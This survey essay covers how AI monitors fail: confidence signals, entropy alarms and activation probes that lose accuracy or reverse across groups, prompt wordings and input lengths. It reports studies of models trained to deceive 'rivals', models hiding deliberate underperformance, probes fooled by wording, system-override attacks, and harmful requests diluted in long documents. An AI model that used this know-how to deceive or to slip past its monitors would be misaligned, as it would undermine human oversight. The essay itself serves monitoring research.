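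The theorem doesn't cover the mixed results. In the worst groups of Waterbirds and CheXpert-device, accuracy starts above 50%, but a long tail of confident mistakes makes the margins asymmetric. Jones and colleagues extend their result to skewed distributions only when the skew pushes accuracy in the same direction as the starting point. Here the skew pushes the other way, and they leave the case open. An operator therefore can't assume that abstention is harmless in every group with accuracy above 50%. The X-ray result also matters in practice, since patients with fluid around the lung but no chest drain may be the ones no doctor has diagnosed yet.

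An operator couldn't recognise these groups during use, because they are defined partly by the correct label. A system can't apply a special threshold to blond men without already knowing that they are blond. If it used one threshold for all men, the many dark-haired men, whom the model labels correctly, could hide the reversal again.

Jones and colleagues tested a repair applied during training, *group distributionally robust optimisation*, which minimises the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss instead of the average loss. The resulting models had similar accuracy across groups, and abstaining then improved accuracy for the worst group on all five datasets, although small gaps remained on Waterbirds and CheXpert-device. The method needs group labels for the training data, so it can't protect unlabelled groups.

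Accuracy in two other MultiNLI groups still dropped at very low coverage. The researchers read the 20 most confident examples from these groups and found that 17 were mislabeled. Some of a model's most confident "mistakes" on a benchmark may therefore be correct answers.

### Unfamiliar members of familiar categories

A group can also be new to the model. Su, Julbe i Juanola and Hu (2026), in *Subtype Robustness Is Not Just Accuracy*, trained image classifiers to name broad categories such as "dog" or "fungus", using photos of only some subtypes of each. They then tested the classifiers on other subtypes, such as dog breeds absent from the training data. The correct answer for a new breed is still "dog", so these photos are part of the classifier's task.

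On 25 broad ImageNet categories, ResNet-50, a standard network, was right on 91.0% of photos of familiar subtypes and 60.7% of photos of unfamiliar ones, but its average confidence fell only from 93.4% to 82.3%. Across five network designs, accuracy dropped by 29 to 40 points on four of the five datasets and by 7 to 13 points on the fifth, a collection of plants and animals with thousands of training species. Confidence never dropped by more than 16 points.

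Part of this is overconfidence, which an operator could correct by rescaling the scores. But confidence also became worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. The AUROC for detecting errors from low confidence fell by 0.15 to 0.18 on the first four datasets and by 0.05 on the fifth. Confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent, so the signal weakened but did not reverse.

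The researchers also checked whether confidence always falls less than accuracy. They degraded photos of familiar subtypes until ResNet-50 lost as much accuracy as it had on unfamiliar ones. Averaged over four datasets, confidence fell by 17.3 points on the degraded photos, compared with 9.9 points on the unfamiliar subtypes. A test with blurred or noisy inputs can therefore overstate how much confidence will fall on new kinds of input.

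Su and colleagues tried two standard remedies, including *temperature scaling*, which divides the model's raw scores by a constant to make its probabilities less extreme. A constant chosen on familiar subtypes reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on unfamiliar ImageNet subtypes from 21.7 to 17.8 points. A constant chosen on the unfamiliar photos closed most of the gap, but the operator would have to know which photos are unfamiliar to use it.

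The second remedy was to detect the unfamiliar photos. At a threshold that flagged 5% of the familiar photos, flagging by low confidence caught only 12 to 16% of the unfamiliar ones on three datasets and 6% on the plants and animals. Another score measures how far a photo's internal representation lies from those of the training classes. Its AUROC was 0.45 to 0.47, so it rated unfamiliar subtypes as slightly less novel than familiar ones. The researchers attribute this to a network trained only to recognise dogs giving all dogs similar representations.

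Variety in the training data helped. The dog category, with 117 training subtypes, stayed well calibrated on new ones, while categories with few subtypes were the most overconfident. Raising the number of subtypes per category from one to four, with the number of photos fixed, reduced the gap in calibration error between familiar and unfamiliar subtypes from 31 to 23 points. Starting from a network already trained on a wider set of images also reduced this gap on ImageNet, from 19.2 to 12.8. All of these results come from image classifiers, and nobody has yet run the same test on language models.

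### How a bias towards "yes" reverses a signal

*Answer entropy* measures how widely a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens as it writes an answer. It is near zero when almost all of the probability goes to one token, so operators can use high entropy as an alarm. *When Thinking Hurts* (Singal, 2026) tested answer entropy on two benchmarks with Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, an open model that takes images as input and writes out its reasoning before it answers. POPE asks whether an object appears in a photo, and in half of the questions it doesn't. HallusionBench has harder questions about visual illusions, edited images and charts.

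The aim was to detect hallucinated objects and features, where the model answers "yes" but the correct answer is "no". (Singal calls these errors false positives, but they are the model's wrong answers, not the detector's false alarms.) On HallusionBench, answer entropy detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.726. On POPE, the AUROC was 0.392, so wrong "yes" answers tended to have lower entropy than the rest.

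Singal traces this to a bias in the model, which is more confident when it answers "yes" than when it answers "no", whether or not it is right. Every hallucination is a "yes", so its confidence tends to be higher than that of the "no" answers. The published rates imply that the 779 definite answers on POPE consist of 34 wrong "yes" answers, 401 right ones and 344 "no" answers. When the wrong "yes" answers are compared only with the right ones, the AUROC is 0.492. The overall AUROC is 0.392, so the AUROC against the "no" answers must be about 0.28.

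An operator can see whether an answer is "yes" or "no", and so could easily set a separate threshold for each. This removes the reversal, but the signal is no better than chance among POPE's "yes" answers. On HallusionBench, entropy has an AUROC of 0.662 among the "yes" answers, perhaps because its questions are harder and leave more real variation in confidence.

The POPE AUROC of 0.392 is based on only 34 wrong "yes" answers, so its standard error is about 0.05 and it is only about two standard errors below chance. The reversal also appeared when only wrong "yes" answers counted as errors. When Singal counted wrong "no" answers too, the AUROC was above chance, at 0.554 on POPE and 0.602 on HallusionBench.

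Singal also pools the "yes" answers from both benchmarks and reports an AUROC of 0.432 (95% confidence interval 0.386 to 0.478). Pooling must have lowered the AUROC, because the separate benchmarks give 0.492 and 0.662. Most of the wrong "yes" answers come from HallusionBench and most of the right ones from POPE. The pooled result is therefore not necessarily firmer evidence of a reversal, even though its whole interval is below 0.5.

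### One cutoff on nine benchmarks

Even when higher confidence goes with higher accuracy in every domain, confidence can fail as a rule for accepting answers. *Jev-ToM* (Chung, Chan and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a TypeSafe model that chooses between supplied options and gives each a probability. The test uses 11,117 questions from nine benchmarks of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people know, believe or want. The table shows, for five of the benchmarks, what happens if a system accepts only answers with a probability of at least 0.90.

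| Benchmark | Questions | Error rate, all answers | Share accepted | Error rate, accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMATO | 1,396 | 16.4% | 47% | 1.8% |
| ToMi | 254 | 30.3% | 34% | 2.3% |
| CogToM | 2,154 | 18.7% | 61% | 4.3% |
| OpenToM | 2,533 | 40.0% | 62% | 29.0% |
| SimpleToM | 891 | 40.9% | 47% | 34.9% |
| **All nine** | 11,117 | 25% | 57% | 13.0% |

The cutoff accepts almost the same share of answers on ToMATO and SimpleToM, but 12 of the 651 accepted answers (2%) are wrong on ToMATO, compared with 146 of 418 (35%) on SimpleToM. An operator who tuned the cutoff on ToMATO and then applied it to questions like those in SimpleToM would see almost no change in how often the system abstained. OpenToM and SimpleToM together account for 31% of all accepted answers but 73% of the wrong ones.

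Difficulty explains only part of the difference. Jev gets 30% of ToMi questions wrong, yet only 2 of its 87 accepted answers are wrong. The benchmarks differ mainly in how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. On ToMATO, about 29% of the rejected answers are wrong, compared with 1.8% of the accepted ones. On SimpleToM, the figures are about 46% and 35%, so accepted answers are only slightly more reliable than rejected ones.

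SimpleToM also contains two kinds of question. Jev is right on 89.2% of the 297 questions about whether a character is aware of something, but on only 44.1% of the 594 questions about what the character will do or whether the behaviour makes sense. Each question has two options, so accuracy on the second kind is below the 50% mark in the theorem of Jones and colleagues. If the margins on those questions are roughly symmetric, higher confidence should go with lower accuracy there, and the 34.9% error rate would be an average over one regime where confidence is a useful signal and another where it is reversed. Computing the error rate at the cutoff separately for the two kinds would settle this. Chung and colleagues describe the 0.90 cutoff as illustrative and say that each task needs its own validation.

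A smaller study tested whether low confidence is a useful signal for when an AI agent should request human review. It covered 2,004 decisions by Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Confidence was useful on the structured question-answering tasks but had little value on the software repairs. With two models and about 500 decisions per benchmark, the difference between domains is more trustworthy than any exact figure. The benchmarks also differ in ways other than subject. For example, software repairs take many steps, and confidence has separate problems during long agent tasks. The study also compared confidence with agreement between repeated answers, but used only 110 cases, too few for a firm conclusion.

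### Stated confidence that barely varies

Some signals fail because the score is nearly always the same. In *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, Cacioli (2026) gave 524 trivia questions to seven open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek series, and asked for an answer followed by a confidence from 0 to 100. The models got 59 to 76% of the questions right, but on average 91.7% of their stated confidences were 95 or higher. Two models never gave a figure below 50.

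Low stated confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.527 to 0.683, which is above chance for every model. But the signal is limited when many answers share the same stated confidence. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 300 wrong, and states 95% confidence in 920 of its answers and lower confidence in the other 80. Even if all 80 are wrong, the other 220 wrong answers are tied with the 700 right ones, and the AUROC is only 0.63. The operator can set the system to abstain on those 80 answers, on all 1,000 or on none, but not on the least certain 300.

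Recalibration can't separate answers that have the same stated confidence, since any rescaling moves them together. Cacioli therefore recommends checking how much stated confidence varies before measuring its calibration. Asking for one of ten verbal categories instead of a number disrupted the answers themselves, and five of the seven models then got fewer than 5% of the questions right.

The models' stated confidence carried some information. When Cacioli averaged it over the seven models, it tended to be higher on questions that more of them got right, with a rank correlation of 0.50. The study covers only one short prompt, one set of trivia questions and answers generated without random sampling, so it does not show that small models can never state useful confidence. Cacioli fixed the hypotheses and pass marks before collecting the data, which makes the result for this setup stronger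 than most in this area.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, found the same saturation across a wider range of questions. They tested five Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters on factual and mathematical questions and asked for confidence in three ways. The first was a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of the 15,000 replies were 90 or higher. The second was a choice of five verbal labels. The third was a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer scored 1, a wrong answer −2 and a pass 0.

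Under these rules, answering is better on average than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, so a model with 90% confidence should never pass. Yet the models passed on 26.8% of the questions for which they stated a confidence of 90 or more. The rank correlations between the three formats were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25, far below the 0.60 minimum that the researchers had set in advance for treating the formats as measures of the same thing. An operator who rewords the confidence prompt may therefore get a different monitor, even if the model and the questions stay the same.

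### Where confidence remains useful

The same Qwen2.5 models did give useful confidence signals when measured in other ways. Ghosh and colleagues compared three signals on 842 questions, of which the models got 28% right. The signals were stated confidence, taken from the verbal labels; an activation probe that read the model's state before it began to answer; and the agreement between ten sampled answers to the same question.

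The researchers compared the signals by *resolution*, which measures how far the accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. On these questions, resolution ranges from zero, for a signal that gives every question the same score, to 0.202, for one that perfectly separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

| Signal | Calibration error | Resolution | Share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
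| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 16% |
| Activation probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 25% |
| Agreement between samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 31% |

In the comparison by Ghosh and colleagues, stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three signals but was the worst at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Its calibration error was low because, after the researchers rescaled it, it stayed close to the models' average accuracy. Agreement between samples was the most informative signal but took about ten times as much computation, and Ghinassi and colleagues found that it reversed on Gemini's answers to audio questions. Ghosh and colleagues also tested only one family of fairly small models.

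Confidence is most useful when a test on the same model and the same kind of question has shown that it works. Singal gave POPE's 1,000 questions to Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, which is closely related to the model whose confidence signal reversed but answers without first writing out its reasoning. Answer entropy separated its wrong "yes" answers from the right ones with an AUROC of 0.899, compared with 0.492 for the reasoning version. When the system refused the 37% of questions with the highest entropy, accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 87.4% to 96.7%.

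Singal attributes the difference to the written reasoning, which commits the model to an answer before it begins to write that answer and so pushes the probabilities to extremes. But another reasoning model, GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, kept an AUROC of 0.716 on the same questions, so the effect seems to depend on training. For Qwen's reasoning version, the entropy of the reasoning was a better signal than the entropy of the answer, with an AUROC among "yes" answers of 0.647 on POPE and 0.764 on HallusionBench. An operator who switches from the Instruct model to the Thinking model would therefore have to change the monitor's input as well as its threshold.

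## Probes that reverse when the context changes

If two properties always occur together in an activation probe's training data, the probe may learn to detect the wrong one. It still works in contexts where the two keep occurring together. It becomes less accurate when they no longer reliably do, and its predictions reverse when one property is present exactly when the other is absent.

How much a probe's AUROC drops depends on how often the property it detects still matches the one it was meant to detect. Suppose a probe meant to detect harmful requests actually detects the word "attack". Its AUROC for harmfulness is then the average of two rates, the share of harmful requests that contain the word and the share of harmless requests that don't. The AUROC is 1 if the word appears in every harmful training example and no harmless one, and 0.5 if it appears in half of each. On a chess site,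 where the word might appear in 10% of harmful requests and 90% of harmless ones, the AUROC would be 0.1.

### Truth probes and the word "not"

Some of the first clear cases came from truth probes, which give true statements higher scores than false ones. A monitor built on such a probe raises an alarm when the score is low, which doesn't change the AUROC. "The city of Paris is in France" is both true and likely text. Inserting "not" makes it false, but "France" is still a likely next word after "The city of Paris is not in". *The Geometry of Truth* (Marks and Tegmark, 2023) reports that the correlation between a statement's truth and the probability Llama 2 70B gave it was +0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negations.

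Marks and Tegmark also trained a probe to detect likely text, using text that was neither true nor false and ended in either the most likely token or the 100th most likely. The probe accurately distinguished correct Spanish–English translations from incorrect ones because truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95 in that dataset. It did worse than chance on datasets where true statements were improbable.

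Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, found the same pattern in probes trained on truth labels. They trained probes at three layers of a Llama model with about 30 billion parameters, using statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects. The probes correctly classified 81 to 83% of a separate set of scientific facts, but only 37 to 41% of the negated versions. Adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to only 53 to 60%.

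Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explain the failure with two directions in the model's activations. Let *τ* be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *p* be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. One direction carries *τ*, and the other carries the product *τp*. A probe that reads an amount *a* of the first and *b* of the second gives a score of *τ*(*a* + *pb*). Here are two invented probes:

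| Statement | *a* = 0.7, *b* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.3, *b* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| True, affirmative | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| False, affirmative | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| True, negated | +0.4 | −0.4 |
| False, negated | −0.4 | +0.4 |

Tests on affirmative statements cannot distinguish these probes, because the scores on those statements depend only on *a* + *b*. On negated statements the score depends on *a* − *b*, so the second probe reverses. Training on both kinds of statement separates the two directions. The resulting classifier was right on 94% of simple statements and detected more realistic lies with 95% accuracy.

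Whether a probe reverses also depends on the model it reads. Marks and Tegmark found that in Llama 2 13B, the direction from false to true statements of the form "x is larger than y" was opposite to the direction for statements of the form "x is smaller than y". In the 70B version, the two directions aligned.

In 2018, Nalisnick and colleagues found a similar problem in generative models trained on small photos of animals and vehicles. These models, which assign each image a likelihood, gave higher likelihoods to photos of house numbers than to new photos of animals and vehicles. A monitor that treated low likelihood as a sign of unfamiliar input would therefore have tended to rank the two groups in the wrong order. The researchers traced this partly to the house-number photos having less pixel variation, which raises likelihood whether or not the subject is familiar. A model trained on house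 numbers did give lower likelihoods to the animals and vehicles, so testing only that case would have missed the problem.

### The ally and the rival

Jayabahu built a game in which the competing properties are known exactly. A language model receives a secret bit, such as an access flag set to 1. A user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. It answers with a single letter, using a code that changes on every trial, such as K for 1 and L for 0.

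Each trial has four labels. With the secret bit at 1 and the code just given, they are:

| Label | Meaning | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Action | The answer the game prescribes | 1 | 0 |
| Token | Whether the prescribed letter comes first (0) or second (1) in the alphabet | 0 | 1 |
| Emitted | The answer the model really gives | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |

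The changing code separates the token from the action, so a probe can't succeed by reading which letter the model is about to write. But on ally trials, truth and action always match, so a developer who trains a truth probe on these trials gives it the same labels as a probe for the prescribed answer. Jayabahu calls this *perfect aliasing*.

The two probes are therefore identical, because the training procedure receives the same activations and labels for both and so produces the same weights. On rival trials, the truth and action labels are always opposite, so the probe ranks a pair of trials wrongly for action whenever it ranks them correctly for truth. Its two AUROCs on these trials must therefore sum to exactly one. Jayabahu checked this at 751 combinations of model and layer, and the sums were exact apart from rounding. Since the result follows from the labels alone, the check only confirms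 that the code works.

Jayabahu then trained Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, by reinforcement learning. The reward was +1 for a true answer to an ally and +1.5 for a false answer to a rival, with penalties for the other two combinations. In the evaluation, the trained model answered falsely on every rival trial and truthfully on at least 99.8% of ally trials. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally trials averaged an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials over three training runs, which is equivalent to 0.994 for predicting the rewarded answer. A probe trained on both ally and rival trials, with truth labels for both, scored 1.000 on the same activations.

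| Model | False answers to rivals | AUROC, trained on allies | AUROC, trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, rewarded for deceiving rivals | 100% | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, rewarded | 99.6% | 0.023 | 1.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B, only instructed to deceive | 79.7% | 0.015 | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 46.5% | 0.815 | 1.000 |
| Mistral 7B, rewarded, constant answer to rivals | 53.5% | 0.969 | 1.000 |

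In the last two rows, the models learned to give every rival the same answer regardless of the bit, so they were wrong about half the time by chance. Their ally-trained probes didn't reverse. The sum rule holds for them too (0.815 as a truth probe means 0.185 as a probe for the prescribed answer), so aliasing makes a reversal possible but doesn't predict whether one will happen. Whether a probe reverses can also depend on the layer. In several models whose final-layer probes reversed, an ally-trained probe reached 1.000 at an earlier layer.

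The mixed training set had 700 trials and the ally set about 350, and Jayabahu didn't test sets of equal size, so some of the improvement could come from the extra data. The mixed set also needs labelled examples of deception, which an operator may not have if the model hasn't yet been caught deceiving. Jayabahu didn't keep the mixed probe's scores on held-out ally trials, so the results don't confirm that one probe works in both regimes.

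The largest limitation is that the whole experiment uses one game with one-letter answers, and the prompt states the secret bit, so the mixed probe may only be reading a copy of that bit. In a harder version, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers under a stated rule. When Gemma was instructed to deceive rivals in this version, the mixed probe was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which a copied bit wouldn't explain. But none of the models in this version deceived rivals reliably.

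### Refitted and frozen probes

Developers often compare a model before and after a change, such as an update or a new system prompt. They can train a new probe for each condition, or train one probe and keep it *frozen* for both. The two methods can give opposite results.

Jayabahu wrote 15 versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B without changing its weights. One version served as the reference. For each of the other 14, he trained a new probe on that version's ally trials and tested it on its rival trials. The AUROCs ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe trained on the reference version's ally trials scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14, which suggests that the low scores came from the new probes rather than from wordings that reversed the model's internal representation of truth.

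For one wording, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both had classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so the usual validation did not distinguish them. Under two of the wordings, the model deceived rivals at almost the same rate (80.3% and 80.5%), but the refitted probes scored 0.998 and 0.080, so the model's behaviour doesn't explain the difference in scores.

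Freezing a probe isn't always safer. When Jayabahu applied mixed-trained probes from the game with a stated bit to the harder version, on the reward-trained Gemma model, the AUROC fell to 0.282. New probes trained on the harder version reached 1.000 by layer 24. An operator can use the frozen result to check whether the deployed monitor still works, and the refitted result to check whether the activations still contain information that some probe could use. Jayabahu recommends reporting both.

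### When true statements count as lies

Ordinary datasets of lies are confounded because the false statement usually also breaks the speaker's instructions. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) separated falsehood from instruction-breaking with an *expectation-inverted* dataset, which places true and false statements after a prompt telling the model to pretend to be dishonest. False statements then follow the instruction, and true ones count as lies because they violate it.

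The main experiments used Llama 3.3 70B. Within any one dataset, probes had AUROCs above 0.95. Probes also transferred well among five ordinary kinds of truth: definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical. But a probe trained on the expectation-inverted data had an AUROC of about 0.28 on the ordinary kinds. That would happen if the probe had partly learned to detect literal falsehood, which is the "honest" choice in its training data.

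Transfer in the opposite direction also failed, but scores fell to near chance instead of reversing. Probes trained on ordinary truth scored about 0.55 on the expectation-inverted data, where a pure detector of literal truth would have scored close to zero because the labels are reversed. The dishonest prompt therefore seems to have disrupted what these probes read.

Training one probe on all the datasets together restored high AUROCs on each of them, about as high as those of the best specialised probes. Ying and colleagues conclude that general and specialised truth directions coexist, and that training on one kind of data tends to find a mixture of them. They warn that even a broadly trained probe may miss a new kind of deception.

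The researchers could also predict which probes would transfer. They compared the weights of two probes using Mahalanobis cosine similarity, which emphasizes directions in which the test activations vary more. It explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between datasets, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity. This measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes the close fit less surprising, because one of the probes was trained on the test domain and already ranks its cases almost perfectly. The measure also requires labelled data from the new domain, which an operator could use to compute the AUROC directly.

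### Two readings of a score below chance

A truth probe may fall below chance on a deceptive model because the model has lost the information or learned to hide it. Jayabahu cites a study by Taufeeque and colleagues in which probes averaged 0.376 outside their training domain after reinforcement learning that never targeted the probes. Alternatively, the probe may have measured something other than truth from the start.

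Losing information can't by itself explain an AUROC as low as 0.006, because a reversed score still carries information. Hiding information is harder to rule out, since a model might learn to move it to where a particular probe misreads it. In the ally and rival game, though, the reversal didn't require training for deception. Jayabahu compared models rewarded for deceiving rivals with models instructed to do so, using pairs that behaved perfectly in both roles. The ally-trained probes scored 0.000 on both kinds of model.

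A more direct test is to train a new probe on examples where the candidate properties disagree. If it works on held-out cases, the activations still contain the information, but if it fails, the information may be lost or may be in a form that a linear probe can't read. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial version of this test. Its standard probe for Gemma 2 9B was trained by comparing activations on the same factual statement after an honest prompt and after a deceptive one. On questions where the model is under pressure to lie about facts it knows, this probe's AUROC was 0.374. It rose to 0.697 when the researchers replaced the two training prompts with a pair about dishonesty under pressure.

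Only the probe had changed, so the original score can't mean that the model had lost the information. The 0.697 score is somewhat optimistic because the researchers tried many prompt pairs and reported the best for each dataset. They also trained probes on part of each test dataset, and these scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. But Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, point out that testing a probe on the same kind of data it was trained on can't show whether it detects deception or something correlated with deception. These near-perfect scores therefore don't establish what the activations represent.

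The standard probe's labels record whether the prompt was deceptive, not whether the answer was a lie. By Jayabahu's formula, when each question appears once under each prompt, the rate at which these two labels agree is the average of the share of truthful answers under the honest prompt and the share of lies under the deceptive one. In one test, Llama 3.1 8B lied on 11.8% of rival trials under the honest prompt and 68.8% under the deceptive one, so the labels agreed on 78.5% of rival trials. If a model obeys both prompts perfectly, the labels always agree, and no test on those data can distinguish a lie detector from a detector of deceptive prompts.

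The same ambiguity affects results that look reassuring. In *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, Long, Fu and colleagues (2025) asked Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B to judge factual statements under truthful, neutral and deceptive instructions. Probes could predict the instructed answer from the activations in all three conditions. Long and colleagues infer that the factual information survives, while Ying and colleagues cite the study as evidence that probes follow the instructed answer instead of the truth. The data fit both interpretations because Long and colleagues trained separate probes for each condition, and under the deceptive instruction the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for either property would succeed.

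Trials in which the model makes a mistake could resolve some of this. If the model accidentally tells a rival the truth, the prescribed answer differs from the emitted one, and the probe's score shows which of the two answers the probe tracks. Jayabahu's published results don't include this comparison.

A probe can detect the truth without showing how the model uses it. Jayabahu added the mixed-trained probe's direction to the activations of the reward-trained Gemma model. At the strengths he tested, this made at most 2 of 1,000 answers to rivals truthful.

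### Probes that detect the wording of harmful requests

Probes also commonly lose accuracy without reversing, often for the same reason. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes on the activations of seven open models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes correctly classified at least 98.8% of new examples from the training datasets, but caught between 0% and 43% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and AdvBench, which were not used in training.

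These figures come from a fixed threshold, so they don't give an AUROC. But the same table includes Dolly, an unfamiliar set of harmless requests. One probe for Gemma 3 27B flagged 10.2% of Dolly, but none of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 1.2% of those in AdvBench. Four of the seven probes trained with the ForbiddenQuestions dataset flagged a larger share of Dolly than of either harmful set, so at those thresholds they did worse than flagging requests at random.

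The choice of training data may explain this. The harmless examples were mostly instructions, and the harmful ones were questions, so a probe could succeed by detecting questions. A harmful request phrased as an instruction would then look safe.

Wang and colleagues tested whether their probes relied on wording. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful part of each request and keep the rest, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these harmless requests. When GPT-4o also rephrased the requests, the false alarm rate fell to between 0 and 17% in the combinations the researchers tested. Probes also flagged 40 to 80% of harmless questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process. A simple classifier that counted words and short phrases did almost as well as the probes on the original data, so a probe's high accuracy on that data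 is little evidence that it detects harm.

### Reading the situation instead of the outcome

A probe can also accurately detect something other than what the operator needs to know. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026), models solved arithmetic problems in several steps, and the researchers secretly replaced an earlier step with a wrong result. Probes on five model variants detected the corrupted step with AUROCs above 0.98, and detected types of error absent from their training data with AUROCs above 0.91.

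An operator would usually want to know whether the corruption will make the final answer wrong. Goel and colleagues tested whether the probes could predict this by comparing corrupted problems that the model got wrong, despite solving the clean version, with the other corrupted problems. The probes scored 0.47 to 0.53 on this comparison. They gave nearly every corrupted problem a high score, whether or not the model recovered, so an operator could not tell from an alarm which cases needed help.

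The exact failure figures are uncertain, but the reported percentages imply about 86 problems per condition. The models solved at most 31% of the clean versions, so no more than about 27 problems per model could count as failures caused by the corruption. With so few problems, a moderate signal in one model could go unnoticed, but a strong signal in all five would be unlikely to.

One uncertainty signal reversed in this experiment. For Qwen3 4B with its reasoning mode on, the highest token entropy in a solution had an AUROC of 0.308 for detecting corruption, where 0.5 is chance. The model's uncertainty therefore tended to peak lower after a corrupted step than after a correct one. The signal was at chance for the standard models in the same comparison.

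In *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?*, Bhandari and Lingthep (2026) studied AI agents that call software tools, for example to make a bank transfer. They trained probes on ordinary tasks to predict, just before each call, whether it would be wrong, then tested the probes under three kinds of attack. The table compares the probes' results for Qwen2.5 14B with those from the average entropy of the tokens in the call.

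| Condition | AUROC, probe | AUROC, token entropy |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.695 | 0.736 |
| Prompt injection | 0.702 | 0.763 |
| Tool poisoning | 0.731 | 0.759 |
| System override | 0.431 | 0.758 |

The probe still worked under two of the attacks but failed under system override, where entropy hardly changed. Its AUROC of 0.431 there is weak evidence of a true reversal, because it comes from 309 tool calls, many of them from the same tasks. The evidence for a gap between the probe and entropy is much stronger, and the gap remained significant after correction for 72 comparisons. On the two other models, the probe also had its lowest AUROC under system override (0.575 and 0.621), but stayed above chance. Bhandari and Lingthep suggest that activations can reflect an attack without showing whether the next action is correct, but they didn't establish why the probe failed.

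### Deception probes outside their training data

Deception probes face both problems, because researchers usually train them on lies they told a model to produce. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested four lie detectors on 31 open models prompted to lie, and all four worked better on more capable models. Three of them, two activation probes and a detector based on token probabilities, performed much worse on 13 reasoning models trained to hold hidden beliefs. The fourth, a language model that read the written reasoning, remained strong, with an average accuracy of 82% over lies and honest answers. The comparison favours this detector, because Cooney had verified the hidden beliefs by looking for them in the same reasoning.

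Post-training can also weaken a probe. Ying and colleagues tested ordinary truth probes on *sycophantic* lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. The AUROC was 0.74 in the base versions of both Llama 70B and Llama 8B, but only 0.62 in the 70B chat model and 0.59 in the 8B chat model. A probe validated on a base model may therefore be unreliable on the chat model built from it.

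Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, showed that some open models can reliably mislead without making a false statement. Even a probe that detected falsehood perfectly would miss this kind of deception, because it measures whether a statement is false, not whether it misleads.

Probes do sometimes work on hidden behaviour. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested a probe on models trained to conceal a habit, such as deliberately doing badly at mathematics, and to deny it when asked. The probe separated lies from honest answers with an AUROC of at least 0.8 on all but one of the models. The exception was the model that hid its mathematical ability. Its AUROC also changed the most when the previous turn of the conversation contained an example of the hidden behaviour.

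## Monitors on long inputs and long tasks

Length is one of the easiest regimes to recognise, because an operator can count the tokens in a request, or the steps an agent has taken, before anyone knows whether the case is safe. Length also causes many failures, because developers often train and test monitors on much shorter text than the monitors later read. How a monitor fails depends largely on how it turns a long input into a single score.

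### How averaging dilutes a warning

Suppose a probe scores each token and raises an alarm when the average is above zero. A harmful request contains 50 tokens that score +4, and all other tokens score −1. In a 100-token input, the average is (200 − 50) / 100 = +1.5, so the probe raises an alarm. If a user puts the same request in a longer document, for a total of 500 tokens, the average drops to (200 − 450) / 500 = −0.5, and the probe does not raise an alarm. For an input of *n* tokens, the average is 250/*n* − 1, so the probe misses the request when the input is 250 tokens or longer.

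Lowering the threshold can partly make up for this. The table compares these inputs with harmless ones, which average −1. It assumes that the averages at each length are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, since some documents look slightly more suspicious than others.

| Length in tokens | Average, harmful | Average, harmless | Recall at a threshold of 0 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
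| 100 | +1.5 | −1 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 500 | −0.5 | −1 | 0% | 1.00 |
| 2,500 | −0.9 | −1 | 0% | 0.76 |
| 25,000 | −0.99 | −1 | 0% | 0.53 |

At 500 tokens, dilution has caused only a scale shift. A threshold of −0.75 would catch over 99% of the harmful inputs and flag fewer than 1% of the harmless ones. At 25,000 tokens, the request raises the average by only 0.01, a tenth of the normal variation between documents. The ranking has decayed almost to chance, and no threshold can repair it. (If all the variation came from independent noise in single tokens, it would shrink with length too, but more slowly than the signal, so the ranking would still get worse.)

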